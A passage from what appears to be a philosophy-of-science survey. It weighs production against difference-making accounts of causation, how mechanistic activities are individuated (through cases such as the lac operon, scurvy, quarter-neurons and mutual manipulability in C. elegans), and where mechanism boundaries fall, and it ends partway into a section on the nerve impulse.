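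This is a serious problem for Glennan's early view. It is less serious for someone who treats bottom-level activities as basic, since they can say that two charges attracting each other makes the lowest-level counterfactuals true. Ioannidis and Psillos would ask why the charges attract in the same way every time if no law is involved. They also note that a cause can be a particular event at a particular place and time and still fall under a law. So the claim that causing is local does not show that it involves no laws.

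Psillos and Ioannidis have a better argument about relevance. A cricket ball hits a window while a canary sings nearby, and the window breaks. The sound waves also strike the glass and add a minute amount of energy, so the singing is part of what actually happened. Yet we cite the ball, and not the canary, to explain the breaking. Glennan explains this by saying that only some features of the actual event made an actual difference. Psillos and Ioannidis reply that every feature did, if the effect is the breaking in all its detail. To show that the singing didn't matter, one has to compare what happened with a case in which the canary was silent, and that case is not part of the actual event.

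Explaining the break by actual quantities still refers to a possibility. The ball strained the glass beyond its strength, while the sound barely strained it, but the strength of glass is the strain it *would* withstand. We can describe what happened to the window in terms of production, but we need some notion of difference-making to identify which parts of that belong in the explanation. In "Against Activities", Ioannidis and Psillos build on this reasoning to argue that counterfactuals are more fundamental than mechanisms.

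### Lactose removes an obstacle

The gut bacterium *E. coli* makes large amounts of the enzymes that digest lactose only when lactose is present. At other times, a protein called the repressor sits on the DNA beside the genes for these enzymes and blocks RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. When lactose enters, the cell converts some of it into a closely related sugar, allolactose. Allolactose binds to the repressor and changes its shape, so it comes off the DNA and the polymerase can copy the genes. François Jacob and Jacques Monod had worked out the main idea by 1961. Biologists call these genes and their controls the *lac* operon.

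Woodward used the case in 2002 against the idea that causes always produce their effects. Adding lactose starts the copying, so by any ordinary standard lactose causes it. But lactose does this by removing the repressor that blocks the polymerase, without touching the polymerase or passing energy to it. Philosophers call this *double prevention*, because lactose prevents the repressor from preventing the copying.

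Most of the arrows in this mechanism can be described with verbs that name activities. Allolactose *binds* the repressor, the repressor *releases* the DNA, and the polymerase *copies* the genes. The exception is the arrow from the releasing to the copying. The only verb that fits is something like "allows", and allowing isn't a way of bringing about a change in the polymerase. By the standard of Machamer and colleagues, there is a gap in productive continuity, but no biologist thinks that anything is missing.

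One possible reply draws on Machamer's view that an activity that does not occur cannot cause anything, though one can cite its absence to explain why another mechanism was not disrupted. On this view, the polymerase produces the RNA, and lactose only explains why nothing stopped it. This is consistent, but if removing an obstacle is not causing, then many of the causes biologists identify, including much of what controls processes in living things, are not really causes. Calcium, for example, triggers muscle contraction by shifting a protein that covers the sites where myosin grips actin. In the newer account of the sodium channel, depolarisation releases a helix that the voltage had been holding in place.

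Anscombe's view is more flexible here than Machamer's. Her list of causal verbs includes "keep off", which is what the repressor does to the polymerase. Someone who thinks "cause" covers a loose family of verbs could add "unblock" to the family and drop the claim that every member produces change. But the verbs would then have even less in common, and difference-making is the obvious candidate for what unites them.

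The operon also has a control that fits the idea of production. When glucose is scarce, another protein binds near the genes and helps the polymerase attach. Scarce glucose and plentiful lactose both increase copying, so the two controls would look alike if we listed only these facts. A dualist can say that they differ because one increases copying by helping the polymerase and the other by no longer blocking it.

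Interventionists can also distinguish the two kinds of control by doing more experiments, as geneticists do. If a mutation removes the repressor, the cell no longer needs lactose to start copying. If a mutation removes the helper, copying stays low even without glucose. These results do not show which molecules touch each other, but Woodward (2011), in *Mechanisms revisited*, argues that one can capture the appeal of a more mechanical picture by organising facts about difference-making spatially and temporally.

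### A boat that stays where it is

Two causes can also cancel each other, as the earth and the chain do when a lamp hangs still. Persson, in *Mechanism-as-activity and the threat of polygenic effects*, adds the case of a motorboat heading east into a wind that exactly balances its engine. Interventionism handles this case easily, because both the engine and the wind make a difference to where the boat goes. The boat would drift west if the engine stopped and move east if the wind dropped. Persson's objection to activities here rests on a claim about verbs. He argues that someone who pushes against another person's pull can *try* to push, but that for the activity to occur "the pushing and its effect has to occur".

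He seems to be wrong about "push", since someone can push a stalled car for ten minutes without moving it. But he is right about "push over", "open" and "shatter", which require a result. Persson himself distinguishes running, which is a kind of process, from shattering into a thousand pieces, which requires that something end up in pieces. He suggests that the activities in a mechanism ought to involve both a process and its effect, because only then would they guarantee productive continuity.

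A dualist does better to reject this suggestion and, as with the lamp, use verbs that don't imply success. The dualist can then say that the wind presses on the hull while the propeller drives water backwards. Persson grants that the propeller is active, but says that its activity is at the wrong level to count. It's hard to see why, since the engine affects the boat only through the propeller.

The same difficulty arises when the causes do not cancel out. If the wind blows from the south while the boat heads east, the boat ends up to the north-east. John Stuart Mill thought that in such cases both forces have their full effect, and that the boat arrives where it would have if they had acted one after the other. Persson answers that real wind raises waves, which alter what the engine can do. The boat's movement is therefore not what either the engine or the wind would have produced alone,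 nor a simple sum of the two. If that movement is the only activity, the mechanism has one activity but two causes, and it becomes a different mechanism whenever the weather changes, so engineers could not apply what they learned in calm water to other conditions.

This is a good reason not to identify activities by their combined result. If the engine's activity is turning a propeller, it is the same activity in calm and rough water, although it moves the boat less in rough water. Persson also mentions that drugs taken together can have an effect quite unlike the sum of their separate effects. Pharmacologists explain many such cases by finding another activity. Grapefruit juice, for example, strengthens some cholesterol drugs by blocking an enzyme in the gut that would otherwise break down part of the dose. But the explanation still has to include how much each activity contributes in the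 presence of the others, which is information about difference-making.

### What scurvy shows about evidence

A lack of vitamin C causes scurvy, even though a lack of something cannot do anything. Psillos and Ioannidis use the history of the disease to argue that when scientists look for a mechanism, they are only looking for more relations of difference-making.

In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind took twelve sailors with scurvy, kept them in the same quarters on the same diet, and gave each of six pairs a different treatment. The two who ate oranges and lemons improved most quickly, and one was fit for duty after six days. Lind had found something that made a difference, but he thought the disease was caused mainly by moist air. In 1795 the navy made lemon juice a daily ration. Even then people credited the acid in the juice, although two of Lind's other treatments, vinegar and a medicine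 based on sulphuric acid, were also acidic and had worked much less well.

Animal experiments supplied the missing step. In 1907 Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich fed guinea pigs grain to study a different disease, but the animals developed scurvy. Unlike most animals, guinea pigs cannot make their own vitamin C. Five years later Casimir Funk proposed that scurvy results from the lack of a preventive substance. Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated a likely candidate in the late 1920s, and he and J. L. Svirbely then compared two groups of guinea pigs. Those whose food contained the substance flourished, while those on boiled food developed scurvy.

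Researchers used another controlled comparison to replace "citrus prevents scurvy" with "citrus supplies vitamin C, which prevents scurvy", and nobody had to observe vitamin C at work. This bears on Federica Russo and Jon Williamson's thesis that establishing a cause in medicine usually requires both evidence of difference-making and evidence of a mechanism. Psillos and Ioannidis accept the thesis but deny that these are two kinds of evidence. In their view, evidence of a mechanism is evidence about a *mediator*, a factor between cause and effect, and consists of further facts about what makes a difference to what.

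They are right about the guinea pigs, but by that stage researchers had found only what prevents scurvy, not how it does so. Psillos and Ioannidis themselves go further, explaining that vitamin C helps two enzymes to modify collagen, a protein that strengthens skin, gums and bone. Other discoveries of this sort have involved more than comparing treated and untreated groups. Hoagland, for instance, followed labelled amino acids from transfer RNA into protein. An interventionist could call the labelling an intervention, but its purpose was to trace where the molecules went, not to find out whether they made a difference.

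Even if all the evidence did concern difference-making, it would not follow that mechanisms consist of difference-making. A tracker looking for an animal may have only footprints as evidence. Psillos makes this point against the dualists' argument from aspirin, and it applies equally to the argument from scurvy.

Causation by absence is also awkward for production theories. Doctors say that lack of vitamin C causes scurvy, but a strict production theorist has to correct them, because an absence cannot act. The theorist can say instead that the body constantly breaks down old collagen, and that without vitamin C its enzymes cannot make sound replacements. This is a good mechanistic explanation, and everything that acts in it exists. But it explains scurvy only by comparison with a healthy body, in which the enzymes do make sound collagen.

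Difference-making accounts have the opposite problem, because they count too many absences as causes. The sailors would also have stayed healthy if a passing ship had given them lemons, yet nobody says that the passing ships caused their illness. Woodward deals with such cases by counting only possibilities that people take seriously. De Vreese (2006), in *Pluralism in the Philosophy of Causation*, objects that this lets human interests into an account that was supposed to describe an objective core.

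### Actual causes and chancy ones

Bogen gives the most uncompromising defence of production. He holds that what actually happens when a mechanism works is enough to bring about its effect and to explain it, and that what would have happened in other circumstances adds nothing. He grants that scientists need counterfactuals to design experiments and interpret data, but he denies that causation depends on them.

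Bogen (2002), in *Analyzing Causality*, supports this with systems governed partly by chance. If a process is truly indeterministic, there may be no fact about how it would have gone had something been different. In nerve terminals, for example, an impulse often arrives without causing any neurotransmitter release, and sometimes a terminal releases a little without an impulse. When a release follows an impulse, there may be no fact about whether it would have happened at that moment anyway, if the system is indeterministic. Yet it can still be true that the impulse caused the release, by opening channels that let in calcium, which triggered it.

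Interventionists can reply that the impulse makes a difference by making a release much more probable, even if the outcome is uncertain. This works for the general claim that impulses cause releases, but not for a single case, because a release can be spontaneous even when an impulse has just made one likely. To tell whether the impulse caused a particular release, one has to know whether calcium from that impulse triggered it. Production therefore seems to capture something about single cases that difference-making leaves out.

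Bogen also cites the unreliability of neurotransmitter release as evidence against basing causation on regularities. Ioannidis and Psillos answer that a machine that works only occasionally may be faulty but still obey the laws of physics when it works, or the laws themselves may be probabilistic. Only a mechanism whose steps could not be repeated even in principle would count against laws, and they doubt that this idea makes sense. Their answer defends laws against Bogen's example, but it does not supply the missing counterfactual about the single release.

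Jonathan Waskan also thinks that causal claims are about actual mechanisms. He draws on research into how people perceive causes and reason about machines, some of which suggests that people picture the workings rather than run through alternatives. Woodward replies that this conception cannot replace difference-making in describing how mechanisms behave. The canary example supports Woodward, because a complete picture of the workings would include the canary's singing.

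### Can both ideas be right?

In the volume that De Vreese introduces, Campaner argues that the two ideas can coexist. Counterfactuals help scientists discover that A is a cause of B, and mechanisms explain how A brings B about. A trial might show that patients would not have recovered without a drug, but to explain the recovery one has to describe what the drug does in the body. She points out that biology and medicine textbooks are full of entities and activities, and seldom list what would have happened if things had been different. Machamer's position leaves room for counterfactuals, since he recommends stopping or changing an activity to see what happens, though only as a way of finding causes.

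Campaner also suggests that mechanisms could fill a gap in Woodward's account. Psillos objects that Woodward says how to test a counterfactual but not what makes it true, since an experiment only reveals whether it was already true. Perhaps the underlying mechanism makes it true. This is appealing for the car and its key, but at the lowest level it faces the same difficulty as Glennan's view.

Campaner is right about how the two kinds of information work together in practice, but she gives difference-making too small a role. It helps scientists find causes, and it also determines what belongs in the finished explanation. The explanation of the broken window includes the cricket ball's speed because a slower ball might not have broken it, and omits the ball's colour because a blue one would have broken it too.

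| Case | What difference-making captures | What production captures |
|---|---|---|
| The assassin with a backup | That someone had to shoot for the victim to die | That the trainee's bullet did the killing |
| The canary and the ball | That the singing was irrelevant | How the ball broke the glass |
| Lactose and the repressor | That lactose controls the copying | That the polymerase does the copying |
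| The balanced boat | That both causes matter | That the wind and propeller are both at work |
| A single chancy release | That impulses make release likelier | Whether this impulse set off this release |

Ned Hall concluded in 2004 that there are two concepts of cause, production and dependence, and that satisfying either is enough to make something a cause. Longworth is sympathetic, but thinks this theory has counterexamples too, and that moral considerations also influence what people call a cause. Psillos agrees that the two approaches do better together, though he gives priority to counterfactuals. He adds that neither approach reveals the intrinsic link between cause and effect, if there is one.

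Philosophers who accept difference-making can still describe mechanisms by their activities. Craver, one of the three philosophers who introduced activities in 2000, later used Woodward's account to say which components of a mechanism are relevant to the phenomenon. On this combined view, the description must still include activities such as binding and opening, but being an activity no longer makes something a cause.

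## What makes two activities the same or different?

If a description of a mechanism has to name activities, biologists need to know when two names refer to the same activity. Suppose a hormone and a drug both "activate" a receptor. They may do the same thing to it, or different things that have the same result. The problem of *individuation* is to settle what counts as one activity and when two activities are the same.

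Machamer and colleagues think one can individuate activities in much the same way as entities. The most basic criterion is where and when something happens. They add its rate, its duration, and the types of entity and property involved, followed by some more specific criteria:

- *Mode of operation*: some activities need contact, while others work at a distance.
- *Direction*: some forces act along the line between two bodies, and others act at right angles.
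- *Polarity*: gravity only attracts, but electric charges attract and repel.
- *Energy*: chemical bonds differ in how much energy it takes to form or break them.
- *Range*: electromagnetic forces reach further than the forces inside an atomic nucleus.

They do not explain which criteria matter most, or what to do when two of them conflict.

### Two test cases

In a water molecule, an oxygen atom shares electrons with two hydrogen atoms, an activity called covalent bonding. Each hydrogen atom can also attract the oxygen of a neighbouring molecule, which is hydrogen bonding. A second pair of activities moves sodium across the membrane of a neuron. Sodium ions diffuse in through open channels, and a protein called the sodium-potassium pump carries them back out by active transport, using energy from ATP.

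| Criterion | Covalent and hydrogen bonding in water | Diffusion and active transport of sodium |
|---|---|---|
| Place and time | Both go on throughout the water | Both go on in the same membrane, often at once |
| Rate | Hydrogen bonds form and break far more often | An open channel passes up to about ten million ions a second, a pump a few hundred |
| Duration | About a thousandth of a second for a covalent bond, a trillionth for a hydrogen bond | A channel opens briefly, while pumps work continually |
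| Types of participant | Hydrogen and oxygen in both | Sodium and a membrane protein in both, plus potassium and ATP for the pump |
| Mode of operation | Sharing electrons; mainly attraction between slight charges | Random movement through a pore; binding and changing shape |
| Direction | Both are strongest at certain angles | Towards the lower concentration; towards the higher |
| Polarity | Both attract | Does not apply |
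| Energy | About 460 kilojoules per mole to break a covalent bond, about 20 for a hydrogen bond | No ATP; one ATP for every three sodium ions |
| Range | About 1 ångström; just under 2 | Both span the membrane |

Place and time distinguish one hydrogen bond from another, but not hydrogen bonding from covalent bonding. The types of participant don't distinguish them either, since both kinds of bond join hydrogen to oxygen. Their durations differ by a factor of about a billion, but this is because the bonds themselves differ. Hydrogen bonds last longer in colder water, for example, without becoming covalent.

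Whether two activities are the same seems to depend on their mode of operation, and energy is a good guide to that mode, but neither gives a sharp boundary. In the bifluoride ion, a hydrogen atom sits midway between two fluorine atoms. Splitting the ion into a fluoride ion and hydrogen fluoride takes about 160 kilojoules per mole, roughly what it takes to break the covalent bond in fluorine gas. Chemists call the bond in bifluoride an extremely strong hydrogen bond, but they also describe it as partly covalent.

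For sodium, direction and energy together distinguish the activities, but these criteria can conflict with the mode of operation. Many cells take in glucose with a carrier protein that binds a glucose molecule, changes shape and releases it on the other side. The pump works this way too, but the carrier uses no ATP and the glucose moves towards the lower concentration. Biologists call this process "facilitated diffusion", so they give more weight to direction and energy than to the mode of operation. That is sensible when they are working out how a cell uses its energy. A pharmacologist who wants to block the carrier has reason to group it with the pump, because both have binding sites that a drug might occupy.

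The 2000 criteria are therefore a useful list of ways activities can differ, but they don't include a rule for deciding when a difference makes two activities distinct.

### What qualifies as an activity?

The criteria also can be used only if one already knows which goings-on are activities. Machamer and Bogen deny that activities need to have anything in common. Kalewold (2021), in *On the Activities and Parts of the Mechanisms of Life*, describes Peter Godfrey-Smith's objection to this view. A seventeenth-century Londoner could sensibly wonder whether the Great Fire had ended the plague, without having a specific verb for how a fire might do this. If "activity" were only a label for a list of familiar activities, it is hard to see what the Londoner would have been wondering, or how scientists could look for activities that nobody has yet described.

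Glennan attempts a general description of activities with five conditions, and Kaiser gives a similar list of features. Both require an activity to take time, have participants and produce change. Kaiser adds that at least one participant must play an active part.

Illari and Williamson's *In Defence of Activities* rejects the requirement that activities produce change, because of activities such as keeping the body near 37 °C. A defender of the requirement could reply that the components of this activity do produce change. Sweating carries heat away and shivering generates it, and the temperature stays steady when these changes offset others. But keeping the temperature steady is also a component of larger mechanisms, since the body's enzymes work well only within a narrow temperature range, so the same problem arises for those mechanisms.

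Illari and Williamson seem right, but their example raises the question of how *maintaining* a state differs from merely staying in it. A stone deep in a cave also stays at a nearly constant temperature, but it does nothing to keep itself there. The body's temperature, however, would drift if sweating and shivering stopped. So we have to consider what would happen without an activity to recognise that it preserves stability, and that is a question about difference-making.

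Camouflage is harder to count as an activity. A moth that matches the bark it rests on survives because birds overlook it, and biologists have to mention this when they describe the mechanism of natural selection, but the moth is only sitting still. Kaiser cites camouflage as another reason not to require that an activity *involve* change, though she notes that one could keep this requirement and allow states as a further kind of component. That seems the better option for the moth, because if having a certain colour is an activity, there is no longer any contrast between activities and properties. Regulating body temperature differs from camouflage because the body uses energy to do it and adjusts what it does as conditions vary.

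### Strolling and strolls

Nobody can say how many diffusings occur while sugar spreads through a cup of tea. Hornsby's (2012) explanation in *Actions and Activity* is that activity is more like a stuff than like a collection of things, so one can count strolls but not strolling. Someone who says there is beer in the fridge reports what kind of stuff is there, but leaves open whether it is in six bottles or a puddle. Similarly, someone who says that Sebastian was strolling at 2 a.m. reports what kind of activity was going on, but leaves open when he started and stopped.

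A stroll is made up of strolling, much as a puddle of beer is made up of beer. Hornsby distinguishes two kinds of countable things that are made up of activity. A *stretch* of activity ends whenever the activity stops, just as the puddle ends where the beer does. An *accomplishment*, such as running a mile or painting a picture, ends only when it reaches a particular result, so an artist who gives up halfway has not painted a picture, even though they were painting one.

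She is writing about human action, though she suspects the same is true of processes in general. Her account fits biology well. Physiologists can count the openings of a single channel, because each one ends with the channel open, but they measure diffusion by its rate. If an enzyme falls off a gene halfway through, it was copying the gene but never made a complete copy.

The distinction also clarifies the question of whether two activities are the same. Place and time distinguish individual stretches of activity and accomplishments, such as a particular opening of a particular channel. A biologist who asks whether bacteria and people make proteins by the same activities is asking whether the activities are of the same kind, as someone might ask whether two puddles are both beer.

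Hornsby's view also complicates the claim that activities, unlike entities, are never wholly present at an instant. She thinks strolling, as a kind of activity, is wholly present at any moment when someone is doing it, though she would accept that a particular stroll never is.

She also answers the argument that scraping a carrot cannot cause the removal of its skin because it *is* the removal. Someone raising an arm is causing the arm to go up the whole time, so the raising is not an earlier event that sets off the rising. In the same way, to scrape a carrot is to cause its skin to come off. This explains how an activity can be wholly causal, but it means accepting that the activity is not a separate cause of the result it includes.

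### One episode, several verbs

When the enzyme RNA polymerase copies a gene, it binds to the DNA, moves along it and joins the building blocks of the new RNA. Biologists call all this "transcribing". It is unclear whether the enzyme is performing one activity or four.

Binding, moving along DNA, joining RNA letters and transcribing a gene are different types of activity, because some can occur without the others. The enzyme can bind to the start of a gene and stay there without copying anything, and it can slide along DNA without making RNA. In a particular episode of transcription, though, the joining and moving are parts of the transcribing. If the gene is a thousand letters long, the enzyme makes roughly a thousand joins but only one complete copy.

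Verbs can also differ in how general they are. Sliding along DNA and drifting through the cell are both ways of moving. Joining building blocks, however, is a step in transcribing rather than a way of transcribing. Two biologists may therefore use different verbs without disagreeing about what happened. One may be describing a whole activity and the other a part of it, or both may be describing the same activity, one more specifically than the other.

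The choice of verb matters because different verbs help explain different things. To explain why the RNA has its letters in a certain order, we have to describe how each new letter pairs with a letter in the DNA. Describing the enzyme as "moving" does not help explain that order, but the enzyme's speed helps explain how long the copying takes.

### Quarter-neurons

Franklin-Hall argues that mechanists have no principled way to choose between such descriptions. When neurotransmitter reaches one end of a neuron, the neuron releases neurotransmitter at the other end. Textbooks explain this by describing channels, ions and membranes. She constructs three inferior explanations, each of which makes a different error:

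- *Causation*: the first cites a slight vibration of the membrane that always accompanies the process but contributes nothing to it.
- *Carving*: the second divides the neuron into four large chunks, or "quarter-neurons", each of which changes the state of the next.
- *Zooming*: the third describes the interactions of every atom.

All three describe organised parts that change in a regular way, and all three could be entirely true. Mechanists should be able to explain what is wrong with them, but Franklin-Hall thinks they cannot.

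She tests the quarter-neurons against Craver's four requirements for genuine parts: scientists should be able to detect a part by several independent methods, they should be able to use it to change other things, it should exist in normal conditions, and it should have a stable cluster of properties. Quarter-neurons easily meet the first three. For instance, an electron microscope records the density of the material at each point, and the scientist who reads the image decides where one part ends and the next begins.

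Stability looks more promising, but it is hard to say how much to require. Quarter-neurons have some stable properties, so a low standard would count them as parts. The highest standard would exclude even proteins, which lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity, and leave only the basic particles of physics. Franklin-Hall also considers requiring a part to be as stable as the behaviour it helps to explain. But quarter-neurons meet this standard too, because the properties by which they pass on a signal are as stable as the neuron's ability to pass it on.

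One could also leave the matter to scientists, who never mention quarter-neurons. She rejects this as "science reporting". It would be like defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species.

Requiring specific verbs does not rule out quarter-neurons. A dualist can object that "changes the state of" is a filler term, which leaves a gap in the explanation. But a defender of quarter-neurons can truthfully say that each one *conducts* an impulse to the next, and Machamer and colleagues list conducting among the activities that need no further explanation.

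Kalewold considers whether a preference for simplicity would rule out quarter-neurons, since they multiply parts without need. He replies that it would also favour "neuron+", a neuron lumped together with the gap beside it, over treating the two separately. He proposes instead that good parts fit into an "explanatory mosaic", a set of theories in a science that support one another. Neurons are a type of cell whose evolutionary and developmental history helps to explain their properties, while quarter-neurons have no such history of their own. Scientists' preference for neurons therefore has a basis beyond their own judgement.

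The carving error may also be less serious than it looks. Neuroscientists who simulate neurons on computers routinely divide them into short segments, with boundaries chosen for convenience. This does no harm, because the simulation also describes the channels in each segment. So the quarter-neuron explanation seems faulty mainly because it leaves out the channels, rather than because a quarter of a neuron is an unnatural part.

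### Testing what belongs to a mechanism

Craver had also proposed a test for whether a component belongs to a mechanism, which he called *mutual manipulability*. A component's activity belongs to the mechanism for a phenomenon if one can change the phenomenon by changing that activity, and vice versa.

The roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when someone touches its head. To test whether a particular touch-sensitive neuron is involved, a researcher can silence it and see whether the worm still backs away, or stimulate it and see whether the worm backs away without a touch. These are bottom-up experiments. In a top-down experiment, the researcher touches the worm and records whether the neuron fires.

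According to Franklin-Hall, quarter-neurons also pass this test, because damaging one affects the whole neuron and stimulating the neuron affects each quarter. Other critics think the test is incoherent. In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) explain that Craver required ideal interventions in Woodward's sense. An ideal intervention on the worm's reversing would have to affect the neuron only through the reversing. But the reversing is made up of what the neurons and muscles do, so anything that changes it also changes some of them directly. Similarly, nobody can change the weight of a cake without changing the weight of at least one slice.

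Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, answer that researchers never intervene on the whole. They intervene on its input, by touching the head, and then observe its output, the backward movement. A neuron belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the two. Three results together are enough to establish this:

1. Silencing the neuron while touching the head prevents or alters the reversal.
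2. Stimulating the neuron makes the worm reverse.
3. When a touch makes the worm reverse, the neuron is active.

If removing a part changes what a mechanism does, that is sufficient but not necessary to show that the part belongs to the mechanism. Removing one kidney may not affect how the body regulates its fluids, because the other compensates, but both kidneys belong to the mechanism.

Craver and colleagues add that the neuron's activity must match across the experiments. Suppose a touch makes the neuron fire in rhythmic bursts, but the researcher stimulates it to fire steadily at 80 impulses a second. Both are "activation", but the experiments would be about different activities. The amount of activity matters too. Extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but that does not show that brushing the worm with a hair kills the neuron.

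The matching condition requires activities "of the same kind", and Craver and colleagues acknowledge that they have no account of what this means. Their test therefore presupposes a way to individuate activities and cannot provide one. The 2000 criteria help a little, since bursts and steady firing differ in rate and timing. But whether that difference matters depends on whether the rest of the worm responds to it. If bursts and steady firing have the same effect on the muscles, a researcher studying reversing may have no reason to distinguish them.

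Baumgartner and Casini are unconvinced by the new test, pointing out that touching the head does not change the *phenomenon*, which is the link between touch and reversal. Changing that link might require rewiring the worm's brain. They also argue that the new test makes being a component a kind of causing, whereas Craver had set out to distinguish the two. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, agrees that only causal mediation remains, though she thinks the revision removes the incoherence. Aizawa (2025), in *Manipulationist New Mechanism*, objects that the test covers only experiments that connect different levels, while scientists combine these with experiments within a single level.

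A biologist who wants to know which neurons are involved can probably do without a special relation between parts and wholes. Another of Baumgartner and Casini's objections is more serious in practice. The three results are sufficient but not necessary for being a component, so something that fails to produce them may still be one, and the test never shows that anything should be left out. Baumgartner and Casini favour a "No De-Coupling" theory. Nobody can change a phenomenon without also changing some of its components, and they take this as evidence of a relation other than causation.

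### Kalewold's hybrid account

Kalewold tries to individuate activities directly, by combining production with difference-making. He limits his account to mechanisms that work regularly and have a beginning and an end. An activity counts as producing a certain type of change in the next stage of such a mechanism if it meets three conditions:

1. It makes a difference to whether the change occurs, in at least some of the cases in which the change does occur.
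2. Of all the factors that make a difference, it is the one that the change most reliably accompanies.
3. It makes a difference to only a narrow range of types of change.

His main example is glycogen phosphorylase, an enzyme that helps the liver release glucose from its stores between meals. A second enzyme, phosphorylase kinase, switches it from its inactive form to its active form by transferring a phosphate group from ATP to a particular site on it. This transfer is called *phosphorylation*.

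The switch would not happen without ATP, so ATP makes a difference and meets the first condition. But living cells contain ATP nearly all the time, including when the enzyme is inactive. ATP therefore fails the second condition, and Kalewold classes it as a background condition. Body temperature also fails the second condition, and it fails the third because it affects almost everything in the body. Phosphorylation meets all three conditions.

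The first condition excludes the vibrating membrane, because stopping the vibration would not stop the release of neurotransmitter. It also excludes the sound of the heart, because a machine that takes over from the heart during surgery moves the blood without the "lub-dub".

Kalewold thinks his account makes Glennan's condition that activities depend on underlying mechanisms unnecessary. He finds the condition circular, because Glennan defines mechanisms partly by their activities. Glennan replies that an activity and its underlying mechanism are at different levels. Kalewold answers that this leads to a regress, in which the pumping of the heart might owe its productivity to quantum mechanics. Biologists regard phosphorylation as one type of activity, even though different enzymes carry it out in bacteria and in humans. This is a good reason not to individuate activities by their underlying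 mechanisms, even if the condition is not circular.

Kalewold's treatment of ATP is less convincing because it compares an activity, phosphorylation, with the mere presence of ATP. A fairer comparison would be with ATP's giving up a phosphate group to the enzyme, which happens exactly when the kinase attaches one. The second condition cannot separate these, because each accompanies the change as reliably as the other. The account does not establish that they are the same activity described from two sides, though one can say that they are.

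Individuating activities by the type of change they produce also raises a difficulty. Phosphorylation activates glycogen phosphorylase but inactivates glycogen synthase, the liver enzyme that builds glucose into glycogen. If switching an enzyme on and switching one off are different types of change, phosphorylation might seem to be two activities. Biologists call it one because the chemical change, the addition of a phosphate group, is the same in both cases. So Kalewold needs a way to choose how specifically to describe the change, which is the same problem of grain that "transcribing" and "moving" raise.

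Kalewold himself discusses two awkward cases. In the first, a virus lies dormant in a bacterium as long as copies of a certain protein sit on the virus's DNA. Individual copies keep falling off, but at a high concentration others quickly replace them. The high concentration meets all three conditions, yet most of its molecules are doing nothing, and a concentration seems to be a property of a population rather than an activity. The second case is gravity, which fails the third condition because it affects so many things, although its pull on a weight clearly drives some pulleys. He accepts that any strict set of conditions will probably misclassify a few cases.

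### Do scientists draw the boundaries?

Activities and entities belong to a mechanism only in relation to a phenomenon. Craver and colleagues say that there is no *the* mechanism of a worm, only mechanisms for things that it does. An animal's skin or a cell's membrane does not determine where a mechanism ends. As Kaiser observes, the mechanism of muscle contraction includes neurotransmitter outside the muscle fibre and excludes much that is inside it. Looking for parts that interact strongly with one another is not enough either, because someone has to decide how strong the interactions must be.

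Scientists choose which phenomena to study, so they also influence where the boundaries fall. Bechtel concluded in 2015 that mechanisms with definite boundaries do not exist in nature, and that scientists impose the boundaries when they construct explanations. He drew on Shimon Marom's argument that many processes in living things have no characteristic timescale. If events in a neuron's distant past keep affecting it, ever more weakly, nothing in the neuron marks when the mechanism for its present behaviour begins.

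Realists, among whom Kaiser counts Glennan and probably Craver, reply that scientists choose the phenomenon but not what follows from that choice. For example, people can choose whether to measure mountains from sea level or from base to summit, but not which mountain is tallest on either measure.

This reply addresses the dependence on scientists' interests, but it does not fully answer the point about timescales. Even when everyone agrees on the phenomenon, there may be no fact about exactly where its mechanism starts. A realist can concede that this boundary is vague and still hold that the mechanism is real, just as mountains are real even though it is vague where they end and the plain begins.

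Kaiser objects that Bechtel's view would leave a world of loose entities and activities that belong to no particular mechanism. Bechtel could answer that they are not loose, because they are causally connected, and that scientists draw only the boundaries around groups of them. Dualists about activities could accept this too. They claim that binding and diffusing are as real as proteins and ions, which does not require mechanisms to have sharp boundaries.

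Dualists would have more reason to worry if scientists' interests also determined which activities there are. The glucose carrier doesn't show that they do. A physiologist and a pharmacologist may classify its activity differently, since it counts as diffusion for one purpose and resembles pumping for another, but they can still agree that the carrier binds glucose, changes shape and uses no ATP.

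## Does the account work for systems with feedback and no clear parts?

A system is easiest to explain by its parts when the parts behave in isolation much as they do in place. For example, a biologist can move the glucose carrier from a cell into an artificial membrane, and it will still bind glucose and release it on the other side. In many systems the parts don't behave the same way in isolation, because in place each part constantly reacts to the others. Some systems don't even have a single obvious division into parts.

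### Near-decomposability

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them. One of his examples was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles in each room soon reach the same temperature, while the rooms take much longer to match one another. One can therefore study each room on its own over a short period, and needs to know only the average temperature of each room to study the building over a long period.

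Simon used a parable about two watchmakers, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to argue that evolved systems are likely to be nearly decomposable. In the parable, an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever its maker is interrupted. Suppose a watch has 1,000 parts and there is a 1% chance of an interruption as each part is added. A watchmaker who has to assemble the whole watch in one go will succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. One who first builds stable units of ten parts will complete a unit nine times in ten. This is a good reason to expect complex systems to start from stable units, but the units can lose their independence later, as *Buchnera* did inside aphids.

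William Wimsatt described a different difficulty in the 1970s. If one divides a piece of granite by chemical composition, density or electrical conductivity, the boundaries fall in roughly the same places, because each grain is a single mineral. Dividing a fruit fly into organs, cell types, regions that develop together or chemical processes gives boundaries that do not coincide. A single chemical process may run through many organs, for instance, and one organ contains many cell types. An explanation of the fly's behaviour in terms of one set of parts will therefore often have to refer to another.

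Systems with feedback and no clear parts can still fit the minimal definition of a mechanism, which doesn't require the parts to be compact, separate or weakly connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that mechanisms can have feedback loops and components spread throughout a system. But some critics complain that new mechanists have removed so many requirements that calling something a mechanism is now trivial. It is more useful to ask whether describing entities and activities still explains anything when everything in a system affects everything else.

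### Taking a nerve impulse apart

The nerve impulse is a feedback loop. The sodium that enters an axon depolarises the membrane further, which opens more sodium channels and, more slowly, the potassium channels that bring the voltage back down. Because each current both changes the voltage and is changed by it, it is very hard to work out what either current is doing by watching an axon fire.

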